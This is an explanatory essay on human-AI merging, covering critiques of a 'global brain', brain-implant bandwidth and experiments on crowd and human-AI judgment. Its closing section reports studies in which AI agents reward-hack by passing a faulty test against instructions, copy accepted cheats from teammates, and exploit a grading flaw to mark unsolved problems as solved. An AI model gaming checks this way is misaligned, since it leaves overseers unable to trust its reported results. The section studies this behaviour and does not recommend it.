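Torres objects to similar thinking by Altman, who once posted that he was a "stochastic parrot" and so were his readers. The linguist Emily Bender had introduced the phrase to describe programs that string words together by probability, without thinking. Torres argues that if we see people as only biological language models, replacing them with AI seems no worse than one generation succeeding another.

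In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replies that he agrees with Lanier about experience and considers consciousness the most important question. He rejects the label "cybernetic totalist" and accuses Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", which means being too immersed in today's difficulties to see the trend. For example, he says that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted a plan to finish the rest in fifteen years.

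Kurzweil was right about software. Lanier thought people had given no evidence that they could write programs capable of designing their own successors, and he half-seriously predicted "a planet of helpdesks" on which nearly everyone maintained bad code. AI systems now write code, and agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without mathematicians lowering their standards. But better software doesn't resolve the complaint about credit scores, because people may have even more reason to rearrange their lives for a program that sees more of what they do.

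Lanier's most important objection is about responsibility. He says there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility", because whatever happens will be the work of particular people. He and Schneider, who thinks a megasystem could escape everyone's control, can both be right, though their views seem to conflict. If ten factories each release a little waste and together kill a river, the owners are all responsible, even though none of them killed it alone. Similarly, companies that connect their AI services are responsible for connecting them, even if nobody intended the result.

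### When crowds are clever

In *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006) discusses people who trust the collective. Wikipedia kept describing him as a film director because he had once made a short experimental film. Whenever someone corrected the entry, somebody else changed it back within a day, and reporters began to ask about his film career. He cared less about the error than about readers who treated an anonymous text as an authority.

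He thought websites that collected links from other collections of links were worse. In May 2006 he looked at one called popurls. It left out a new approach to diabetes that might prevent nerve damage, gave little prominence to a serious earthquake in Java, and featured a student who had set a world record for eating ice cream. He argued that each layer of collecting made it harder to find a person who took responsibility for what appeared.

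Lanier thinks crowds can sometimes judge well. When a class guesses how many jellybeans are in a jar, the average is often remarkably close. He expects a group to outperform an individual under three conditions: the group does not set its own question, a simple result such as a number can show how good the answer is, and individuals check the quality of the information. The jellybean game meets the first two, since the teacher fills the jar and anyone can count the beans. An autonomous global brain would fail the first by setting its own goals, and no simple number could show whether those goals were good.

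Edge published several replies with Lanier's essay. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, said that he had no particular faith in collectives and that individuals write its articles using their own judgment. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler called this kind of voluntary production "the polar opposite of Maoism". The writer Howard Rheingold similarly distinguished collective action, which people choose freely, from collectivism, which relies on coercion and central control.

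These replies refute Lanier's title and show that Wikipedia comes fairly close to meeting his third condition. But Lanier mainly objected to an attitude, and he said the problem was the way people regarded Wikipedia, not Wikipedia itself. Readers can trust an article too much even if volunteers wrote it freely. They can also trust a chatbot too much when it answers in one confident voice, although millions of people wrote the text behind it.

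### The aim and the people pursuing it

Many of the objections concern who is carrying out the merger and how. They would be much weaker if a public institution ran the network honestly, kept everyone's data private, made nothing from advertising and let anyone leave. Nobody would then manipulate users for profit or reserve the best enhancements for the rich. The fear Lanier expressed in 2000, that the wealthy would become almost a separate species, would also be much less pressing.

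Schneider writes that a global brain is not intrinsically bad. It could resemble the shared encyclopedia that Wells imagined, respect privacy and copyright, and use its sensors to warn people of natural disasters and new diseases. She expects the outcome to depend on national regulation and on relations between countries. For now, though, she suspects that Orwell, who feared an organization with a monopoly on truth, was more accurate than Wells.

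Other objections would remain no matter how good the institution was. The parts of a whole would lose some freedom, and permanent fusion would leave fewer people in the world. Torres would still object to replacing biological humans, even if everyone had an equal chance to upload. Schneider would still doubt that the person who uploads survives, and Lanier would still want readers to know who was speaking. These objections apply mostly to the closest kinds of merging, whereas the complaints about manipulation and surveillance already apply to phones.

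The megasystem problem belongs to neither group, because it comes from having many owners and could arise even if all of them were decent. Putting one institution in charge of everything might solve it, since that institution could redesign any part that caused trouble. But it would also give that institution sole control of a leashed global brain, which is the arrangement Orwell warned about.

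## Can brains be connected to the network well enough to matter?

If engineers can't build a good connection to the brain, merging gives people much less to fear or hope for. How good the connection must be depends on the kind of merging. Heylighen's global brain needs only people who can read a screen and respond, whereas Kurzweil's plan needs a fast two-way link between the neocortex and computers in the cloud. Today's implants are medical devices that let people who can't move or speak operate a computer, in the best cases almost as fast as other people do with a mouse.

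### From electrode to word

Neurons communicate through short electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had paralyzed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink. According to Vance, a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which directs movement. A device the size of a quarter sends the signals to a computer by radio.

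The computer then has to infer the intended movement from the spikes. During practice, the user tries to move a hand in various directions while software records which neurons fire. Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when the user tries to move right and 10 times when the user tries to move left. A rate of 25 then suggests no sideways movement, and 35 suggests a gentle push to the right. One neuron is too erratic to rely on, so the decoder combines many and gives the most weight to those that predict best. It updates the cursor many times a second, so the user can see and correct mistakes.

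Speech decoders work in much the same way, with electrodes in the areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. As the user tries to say a sentence, the decoder estimates each speech sound, and a language model then picks the most likely words. If the signals can't separate "bat" from "pat", the model chooses "bat" when the preceding words are "she swung the baseball". Some of the finished sentence therefore comes from patterns in English that the model has learned.

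*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a speech implant from 2023 that reached 62 words per minute but got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. In 2025 a team at the University of California, Davis reported much better accuracy but no gain in speed. Their implant let a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, communicate at about 56 words per minute, with up to 99 percent of the words right in controlled tests. He had used it at home for nearly two years.

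Researchers often measure such devices in bits per second. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second on a test of clicking targets, while its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

### Writing to the brain

All of this involves reading from the brain. Writing to it is harder, because the engineer has to know which pattern of activity will produce the intended experience, and a pulse of current tends to excite every cell near the electrode. Cochlear implants work well partly because the nerve fibers in the inner ear lie in order of pitch, but nobody has a similar map for ideas.

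Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page reflects this difference. The company is already testing device control and speech in people, but it has not yet begun its trial of restoring sight, and the only recipient of the vision implant listed there is a blind cat named Kaya. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. A newer retinal chip has done better. In a trial published in 2025, about four in five patients gained a meaningful amount of vision, and many could read letters again.

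Stimulating the brain doesn't always write information to it. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose Cortec implant let the patient control a computer and also stimulated the brain to help movement recover. The stimulation treated the patient but carried no information. Producing a sense of touch is closer to what Kurzweil needs. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026) cites an experiment in which stimulating the cortex gave a person a sense of touch from a robotic arm, which improved their control of it.

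Electrodes also displace brain tissue, which limits how many a surgeon can implant. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, while the brain has nearly 100 billion neurons. One alternative is to lay living neurons on the surface of the brain and let them grow connections into it. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes tests of this idea in mice. As a group, eleven mice learned within three days to control a tone with the grafted cells, so reading from the cells worked. Writing to the cells with light worked in only three of seven mice, after an average of 21 days' training. Science Corporation, a rival founded by two of the inventors named on the patent, hopes to test its own version in a person within 16 months.

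### Trials and promises

Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA approved the trial, not the implant. People with ALS may be eligible, but the announcement didn't include the number of participants or an end date. A competitor, Synchron, threads its implant through a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull, and was preparing its own pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026).

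Healthy people are unlikely to accept brain surgery just to get a better input device, so the plans that matter most for merging are those that avoid surgery, which are also the least developed. Altman's Merge Labs says it wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, but it has yet to show this working in a person. The nanoparticle system from Subsense (2026), which Kurzweil advises, has not reached trials in people.

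*'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech also raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, using chips licensed from a maker of ultrasound scanners. Ultrasound usually detects brain activity through changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons by a second or more. This delay is acceptable for many medical purposes but slow for conversation.

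### Three brains and a falling block

Kurzweil's last step is communication from brain to brain, and experimenters have tried a very simple form of it. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) connected people in five groups of three, who played a game like Tetris. Two senders in each group could see whether a falling block needed turning to fill a gap. Each answered by looking at one of two lights, one flashing 17 times a second and the other 15. The brain's visual areas follow the rhythm of a flashing light, so electrodes on the scalp showed which light the sender had chosen.

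The receiver couldn't see the gap. For each sender, a magnetic coil delivered a pulse to the back of the receiver's head. Only a "yes" pulse made the receiver see a brief flash that wasn't there. The receiver then decided whether to turn the block, again by looking at a flashing light. The senders had one chance to correct a mistake.

On average, the groups got 13 of 16 blocks right, where guessing would have given 8, even though the software falsified one sender's answer in 10 of the 16 trials. The receivers gradually learned which sender to trust from the flashes alone.

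Each message carried at most one bit. In practice, the reliable sender's decisions shared about a third of a bit of information with the receiver's. A nod would have communicated the decision more reliably and without equipment, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware was out of proportion to the result. They expected brain scanners to raise the rate, but no clearly stronger result seems to have followed in people. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses a set-up like BrainNet as its example and treats an "Internet of Brains" as a concept that future networks would make possible.

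BrainNet shows that people can cooperate through such a link. But no thought about blocks passed from one brain to another; the flash meant "turn the block" only because the experimenters had told everyone so beforehand.

### No common code

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that transferring thoughts between brains is fundamentally difficult because brains, unlike computers, have no shared format for exchanging information. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, shaped by genes, experience and chance. The cells that become active when one person thinks about a mortgage therefore have no ready counterparts in someone else's brain, so copying the pattern across would not convey the thought.

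Software could get around Bostrom's problem by learning each brain's code separately. Speech decoders already do this. They train on signals from the person who will use them and produce English, which other people understand. If software could write to the brain as well as it reads from it, two people could exchange sentences silently. But they would still be communicating through language, which they can already do by telephone.

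Another reply is that the brain can learn the code itself. People with new cochlear implants often find that speech sounds strange at first and makes more sense after months of practice, and the mice in Neuralink's patent needed weeks. This is good evidence that a brain can adapt to a new channel, but it is also evidence against instant downloads, because adapting is a kind of learning and takes time.

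A more ambitious answer is that AI could compare very detailed recordings of two brains and translate directly between them. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule that out, and AI has become much better at finding patterns since he wrote. But the translator would still need to record a great many neurons in both brains and send signals to the right ones.

Even a perfect translation would not be enough to transfer skills. Boxuan Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The copied pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, which developed together over years of practice. Kurzweil's wish to download French would face the same problem with pronunciation, though perhaps not with vocabulary. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas into a brain.

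### The cable or the brain

Musk's case for a faster link assumes that people think much faster than they can type or talk. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They estimate that human behavior carries only about 10 bits per second, whatever form it takes.

Their simplest calculation is for a fast typist. At 120 words per minute, or two words a second, and five characters per word, the typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit on average. Anyone who reads "the next let" can guess the "ter". So

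2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The senses take in far more information than a typist's fingers put out. A single color-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has six million of them, for a total of roughly 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain discards all but about one part in a hundred million of what the senses take in before it reaches the typist's fingers.

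Slow fingers might explain the typist's rate, but not the record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has some 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. He then took slightly longer to carry out the solution than he had to study the cube. If his hands were the bottleneck, he should have memorized the arrangement much faster than he could turn the cube.

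The time needed to take in or produce a book of 3 million bits varies widely across these rates. At one bit per character, such a book has about 600,000 words, the length of *War and Peace*.

| Activity or channel | Bits per second | Time for the book |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 1.5 | 556 hours |
| Speech implant, 62 words per minute | about 5 | 161 hours |
| Fast typing | 10 | 83 hours |
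| Listening to English | 13 | 64 hours |
| Reading | 28–45 | 19–30 hours |
| Optic nerve, at full capacity | 100 million | 0.03 seconds |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea of a better cable. A file of the book reaches an e-reader in about a second, and a healthy person already has a cable into the brain that could carry the whole book almost instantly. Reading it still takes days because the delay comes after the words arrive.

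Reading alone shows that the estimate of 10 bits per second is rough. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, replies in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that people stay below 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks. The higher figure is better for his business, but it allows at most a fivefold gain, and Musk wants a link fast enough for symbiosis with AI.

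A more serious objection is that these tests measure only deliberate tasks with a right answer. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but says that unconscious activity such as walking could run at much higher rates. An implant that controlled an artificial leg might therefore make good use of a fast connection, but it is less clear how fast signals for balance would help anyone understand an AI's plans.

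Boxuan Jiang adds that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, where tests of behavior can't find it. He thinks the size of any such stream is a question for experiments. But he distinguishes what a device can record from what it can decode, and both from what a person can recognize and endorse. Neuralink's chip samples each of its 1,024 electrodes about 20,000 times a second at 10 bits a sample, or about 200 million bits per second. From this data, the user produces a few bits of intended movement. More electrodes will make those few bits more reliable, which matters a great deal to a patient, but they won't make the user form intentions a thousand times faster.

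Kurzweil has an answer that Musk lacks, because he wants to add more cortex as well as a faster connection. People seem to pursue one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Extra layers in the cloud might consider thousands at once. That would be a real change, but the person would still have to receive the result. Receiving only a finished conclusion would be much like asking a chatbot. If the person wanted to follow the reasoning, the slow part of the brain would limit them again, unless the new layers somehow replaced that part too. No experiment has come close to testing this.

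### Two timetables

Merging can help people keep up with AI only if it arrives in time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

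The LINK trial will follow participants for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). A person who received the implant in December 2026 would finish in December 2028. Neuralink may be able to apply for approval using earlier results. But the product would let people with severe paralysis control a computer, and regulators would accept risks for those patients that they wouldn't accept for a healthy office worker. A two-way link to the neocortex would need a different device, new animal studies and its own trials.

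The forecast could easily be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warned of possible errors. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, they had erred on the side of caution, when even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up in AI progress that they now infer. If the new forecast is five years too early, superhuman researchers will arrive in 2032, and a brain link for healthy people might still be in early trials.

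AI might help to design the link, as Kurzweil expects. It could shorten the years of laboratory work and find better decoders, but it can't shorten a two-year follow-up meant to show what the implant does to a brain over that time. A deliberate slowdown in AI would do more to align the timetables for AI and brain implants than any likely improvement in electrodes.

### What a phone already does

For someone who can't speak or move, an implant can restore conversation, work and some independence. Healthy people can already talk without surgery, and Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk "could just use a telephone". Ordinary narration runs at about 160 words per minute, more than twice the speed of the speech implants.

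They recommend much the same for many patients. A camera and a computer can describe a room aloud to a blind person, and most paralyzed people can direct a machine with a few spoken words. This advice is hard to fault on bandwidth, but it underrates how much people value seeing a face or moving a hand for themselves.

A brain implant linked to the network would still save healthy people some time. Someone who looked up 50 things a day, at 15 seconds each, would save about 12.5 minutes a day if the answers came instantly. Silent, hands-free control would be useful too. These are good reasons to buy one, but they wouldn't let anyone match a superhuman researcher.

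Heylighen's global brain needs even less from implants, because existing connections are already good enough for it. If all eight billion people acted at 10 bits per second, their combined output would be 80 billion bits per second, which is less than a single modern fiber-optic cable can carry.

Keeping up with the machines might also mean staying in charge of them without matching their speed. A slow channel can be enough for giving orders, since a few words from a president can move an army, but checking the work is harder. The 10,000 AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours. In that time, a person working at 10 bits per second without sleep could take in little more than one long book. Anyone who supervises such a group has to rely on summaries, and an implant would not make those summaries more truthful.

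## Do connected people and AI systems think better together?

Researchers can study this question without better implants, because phones already let people see what others think. For years they have put people, and more recently AI agents, into small networks and changed who hears whom. Connection improved the judgment of some groups and worsened that of others. Much depended on whose mistakes spread and whether anyone caught them.

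### Five guesses

Suppose five people guess how many books are on some shelves, and the correct number is 100. If they guess alone, some guesses will be too high and others too low, so averaging them will partly cancel the errors. If they confer first, the result depends on whom they listen to.

| How they guess | The five guesses | Average | Average squared error of one person | Variety | Squared error of the average |
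|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70, 84, 96, 120, 140 | 102 | 634 | 630 | 4 |
| All move halfway toward the loudest person, at 140 | 105, 112, 118, 130, 140 | 121 | 599 | 158 | 441 |
| All move halfway toward the group's average | 86, 93, 99, 111, 121 | 102 | 162 | 158 | 4 |

"Variety" is the average squared distance between the guesses and their own average. The last three columns always follow one rule, the diversity prediction theorem:

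squared error of the average = average squared error of one person − variety

The loud person raises the error in the group's average from 2 to 21, even though the typical member becomes slightly more accurate. But losing variety isn't harmful in itself. The group in the last row loses just as much variety, yet its average stays as accurate as before and its members become far more accurate.

Averaging can't remove errors that everyone shares. Suppose a typical guess is off by 20. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses will typically be off by only 2. But people who read the same newspaper tend to make the same mistakes. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* guesses has an error variance of

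σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors in people's guesses have a correlation of 0.25, the average of 100 guesses is typically off by about 10.1, and the average of eight billion guesses by 10. Connecting everyone on the planet would therefore hardly improve on the average from a hundred people, unless the additional people made different mistakes.

### Are some groups generally clever?

Guessing a number is a narrow skill, but a global brain would have to solve many kinds of problems. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) assigned 699 people to groups of two to five and looked for the same pattern in how the groups performed.

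In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and bargaining, and then played checkers against a computer. One common factor accounted for 43 percent of the differences in scores, and the next largest for 18 percent. A group's score on the common factor predicted its success at checkers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. Its members' average intelligence did not reliably predict that success. A second study with 152 groups gave similar results.

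Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Taking turns may make a group cleverer, but the effect may also run the other way, since people are more likely to share the talking when everyone has something useful to say.

Other researchers doubt that the general factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six samples and found that it explained little of the performance on many tasks. They suspected that people who made no effort had inflated even this small effect. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found support for a general ability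 made up of collective memory, attention and reasoning. The pattern was clearest in groups that had worked together for some time. Woolley also co-wrote this analysis, so it isn't a fully independent check.

The objection most relevant to a global brain comes from an experiment in which groups communicated through a text-based online tool. According to LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better*, groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another. The researchers concluded that Woolley and colleagues had measured the ability to work well face to face. If so, we can infer little from their work about strangers who know each other only through text.

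### When people see each other's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Zurich in which 144 students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. They saw nobody else's answers for two of the questions, and either the group's average or every individual answer for the others.

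When students saw other answers, their guesses moved closer together, but the group's error hardly fell. The truth often ended up near the edge of the range of guesses, and the students became more confident. Anyone who asked such a group for advice would have heard a dozen people agree confidently, though they had little more reason for confidence than before.

How accurate the crowd seemed also depended on how the researchers averaged the guesses. The right answer for murders was 198, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives very high guesses less weight, was 174.

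Six years later Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more hopeful result with 1,360 people online. They built networks of 40 people. Each person made a guess, then twice saw the average guess of their neighbors and could revise their own. In half the networks everyone had the same number of neighbors, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

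In the equal networks, the spread of guesses shrank by 43 percent, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's average also fell by 10 percent. People who revised their guesses alone did not improve this way. The networks with a dominant center followed the central person's guess. Their error fell by 43 percent when that guess pulled the average toward the truth and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the average away.

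The equal networks improved because accurate people changed their guesses less than inaccurate people did. If all five guessers at the bookshelf move halfway toward their average, it stays at 102. If the person who guessed 96 stays put while the other four move, the average falls to 101.4, a little closer to the truth.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Lorenz and colleagues used small groups, so they could easily have missed a 10 percent improvement. They also judged each group by its geometric mean, whereas Becker, Brackbill and Centola found gains in the ordinary average and the median.

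Whether unequal influence helps a group also depends on its members' starting guesses. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed four experiments, including these two, with a total of 2,885 people. When a few people guess absurdly high, as they did about Swiss murders, their guesses distort the ordinary average, and a group can gain by giving some members more influence than others. If the guesses are spread evenly around the truth, the average is already good and unequal influence tends to make it worse. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for crowd judgment, but Almaatouq and colleagues found no single pattern of influence that suits every task.

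A later test with 4,000 people makes the 2017 gains look less dependable. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, had 100 groups of 20 exchange only numbers and another 100 talk freely in a chat room. Exchanging numbers improved the average guess in 45 groups and talking improved it in 54, and neither result is clearly different from chance. Discussion helped in 69 percent of cases when most people's first guesses lay on the same side of the average as the truth, and in 40 percent when most lay on the other side. Groups also did better when the person who sent the most messages was on the same side as the truth, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

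So a group benefits when the people who know more have more influence. When nobody can tell who those people are, equal influence is safer, because it at least keeps one mistaken person from misleading the whole group.

### Feeds and hostility

Most people online are arguing, or watching others argue, in a feed sorted by software, rather than estimating anything. In the experiments that *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reviews, people felt more hostile toward the other political side after talking with like-minded people and less hostile after talking in mixed groups. Whether contact makes people more cooperative, as Heylighen hopes, therefore depends on whom they meet and what they see of them.

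During the 2024 American election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. They describe the experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and software moved them up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The reordering did not significantly change how much people engaged with the site.

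The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the two-point effect is roughly equal to three years of natural change. That comparison would mean more if the effect lasted three years, which a ten-day experiment can't show.

In a much longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) spent six months altering the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people who had installed a browser extension, to compare five new ranking methods with the platforms' own. The new methods reduced hostility between the parties without lowering engagement. But only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for at least a week, so the result describes people who were unusually willing to keep using research software.

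A feed can also change people's opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which American users of X saw either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved toward conservative positions, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. This may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the ranking off, found no political effects. Disconnecting people from a system may therefore not undo its effects on them.

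### Machines as mediators and partners

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that people could reach agreement through free and fair argument. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the likely winner and revised it after members criticized it.

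More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, and a professional might have done better. The machine also didn't check facts, so if five people all believed the same false rumor, it could write a statement that expressed their shared view well but was wrong.

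In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments on political persuasion in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This gives some support to Schneider's fear of manipulation, although people can recognize persuasion more easily in an experiment than from a friendly assistant they consult every day.

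A person and an AI don't automatically make a good team, even when nobody is trying to persuade anybody. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, people made the result worse, presumably by overruling it at the wrong moments. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so people are now the weaker partner more often.

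### Similar ideas

A billion people who consult the same model may begin to think alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from an AI model. Readers thought the AI's ideas improved the stories, especially those by less creative writers, but they also made the stories more alike. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues reported that AI writing suggestions pushed Indian writers toward Western styles, even when they were describing their own food and festivals.

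This sameness isn't inevitable. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people a mix of ideas from earlier participants and from AI before asking for their own. Groups that saw many AI ideas came up with a wider range of ideas, though not more creative ones. A model can evidently increase variety by adding something new to a conversation, even though it reduces variety when it finishes everybody's sentences in the same way.

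The stakes are higher for judgment than for short stories. If most people check a medical or financial question with the same model, they share its mistakes, and averaging their opinions can't remove them. The correlation in the formula goes up, so adding more people no longer helps much.

### Relying on the machine

A network also needs members who can notice mistakes, which they can't do if they have stopped learning the subject. There is less evidence on how AI affects learning than the public debate suggests. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026), Education Week described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI and learning, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

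In one of the clearest experiments, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They reported in 2025 that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, those students did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well on the exam as students without AI. The hints prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more mathematics.

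Experienced professionals may lose skills too. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI that points out such growths. Afterward, the rate was 22 percent when the doctors worked without the AI. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, and a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the drop. The second period began within months of the AI's arrival, so if reliance on it caused the drop, the effect was quick, even in doctors with years of practice.

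Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Most people can't navigate by the stars and don't need to. But the loss is a problem when people are supposed to supervise a machine that does the task, because they need the skill most when the machine is wrong.

### Cheating among agents

AI agents can share their work almost instantly, so they give some idea of what happens in a much tighter network. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve and not to write code just to pass a test. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated.

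When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to cheat.

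Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbors without being told whether it had passed. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That gap alone doesn't prove that agents copied their neighbors, since neighbors might have started to cheat for the same reasons. The team experiments are better evidence because Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

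Warnings helped most when they came early. In the networks, warnings posted by honest agents kept cheating to 12 percent instead of 30 percent. In the teams, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20 percent if the record omitted the outcome.

These results may not apply to every kind of agent. All the tasks were programming problems, and all 12 networks ran on a single model. When the 3,055 agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. A network of different models might therefore limit cheating that spreads easily among copies of one model.

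Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among AI agents even though it had not planted a cheater. A hundred agents worked together on 71 open problems and correctly solved 37 of them in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the software that graded the answers. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had the remaining 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. The shared library worked much like the trails in Heylighen's global brain, and the agents followed one to a high score because the system had no way to check whether high-scoring answers were correct.

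### From 256 agents to eight billion people

The world has about thirty million times as many people as Vaid's largest networks had agents. Experiments on human crowds are also small. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers, but from only about 2,000 people. Anthropic has begun to study how agents behave together, but says it still has "a lot of uncertainty" about what this looks like at scale.

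Experiments on group judgment differ from a global network in more than size. Most use questions with known answers so that responses can be scored, but there is no known answer to how two countries should share a river. Participants who are unhappy also can't start a rival network, form a party or replace whoever runs the one they are in, as people do in the real world. Experiments can therefore show that a kind of connection helps or harms, but not how large the effect would be across a planet where people can resist or change the network.

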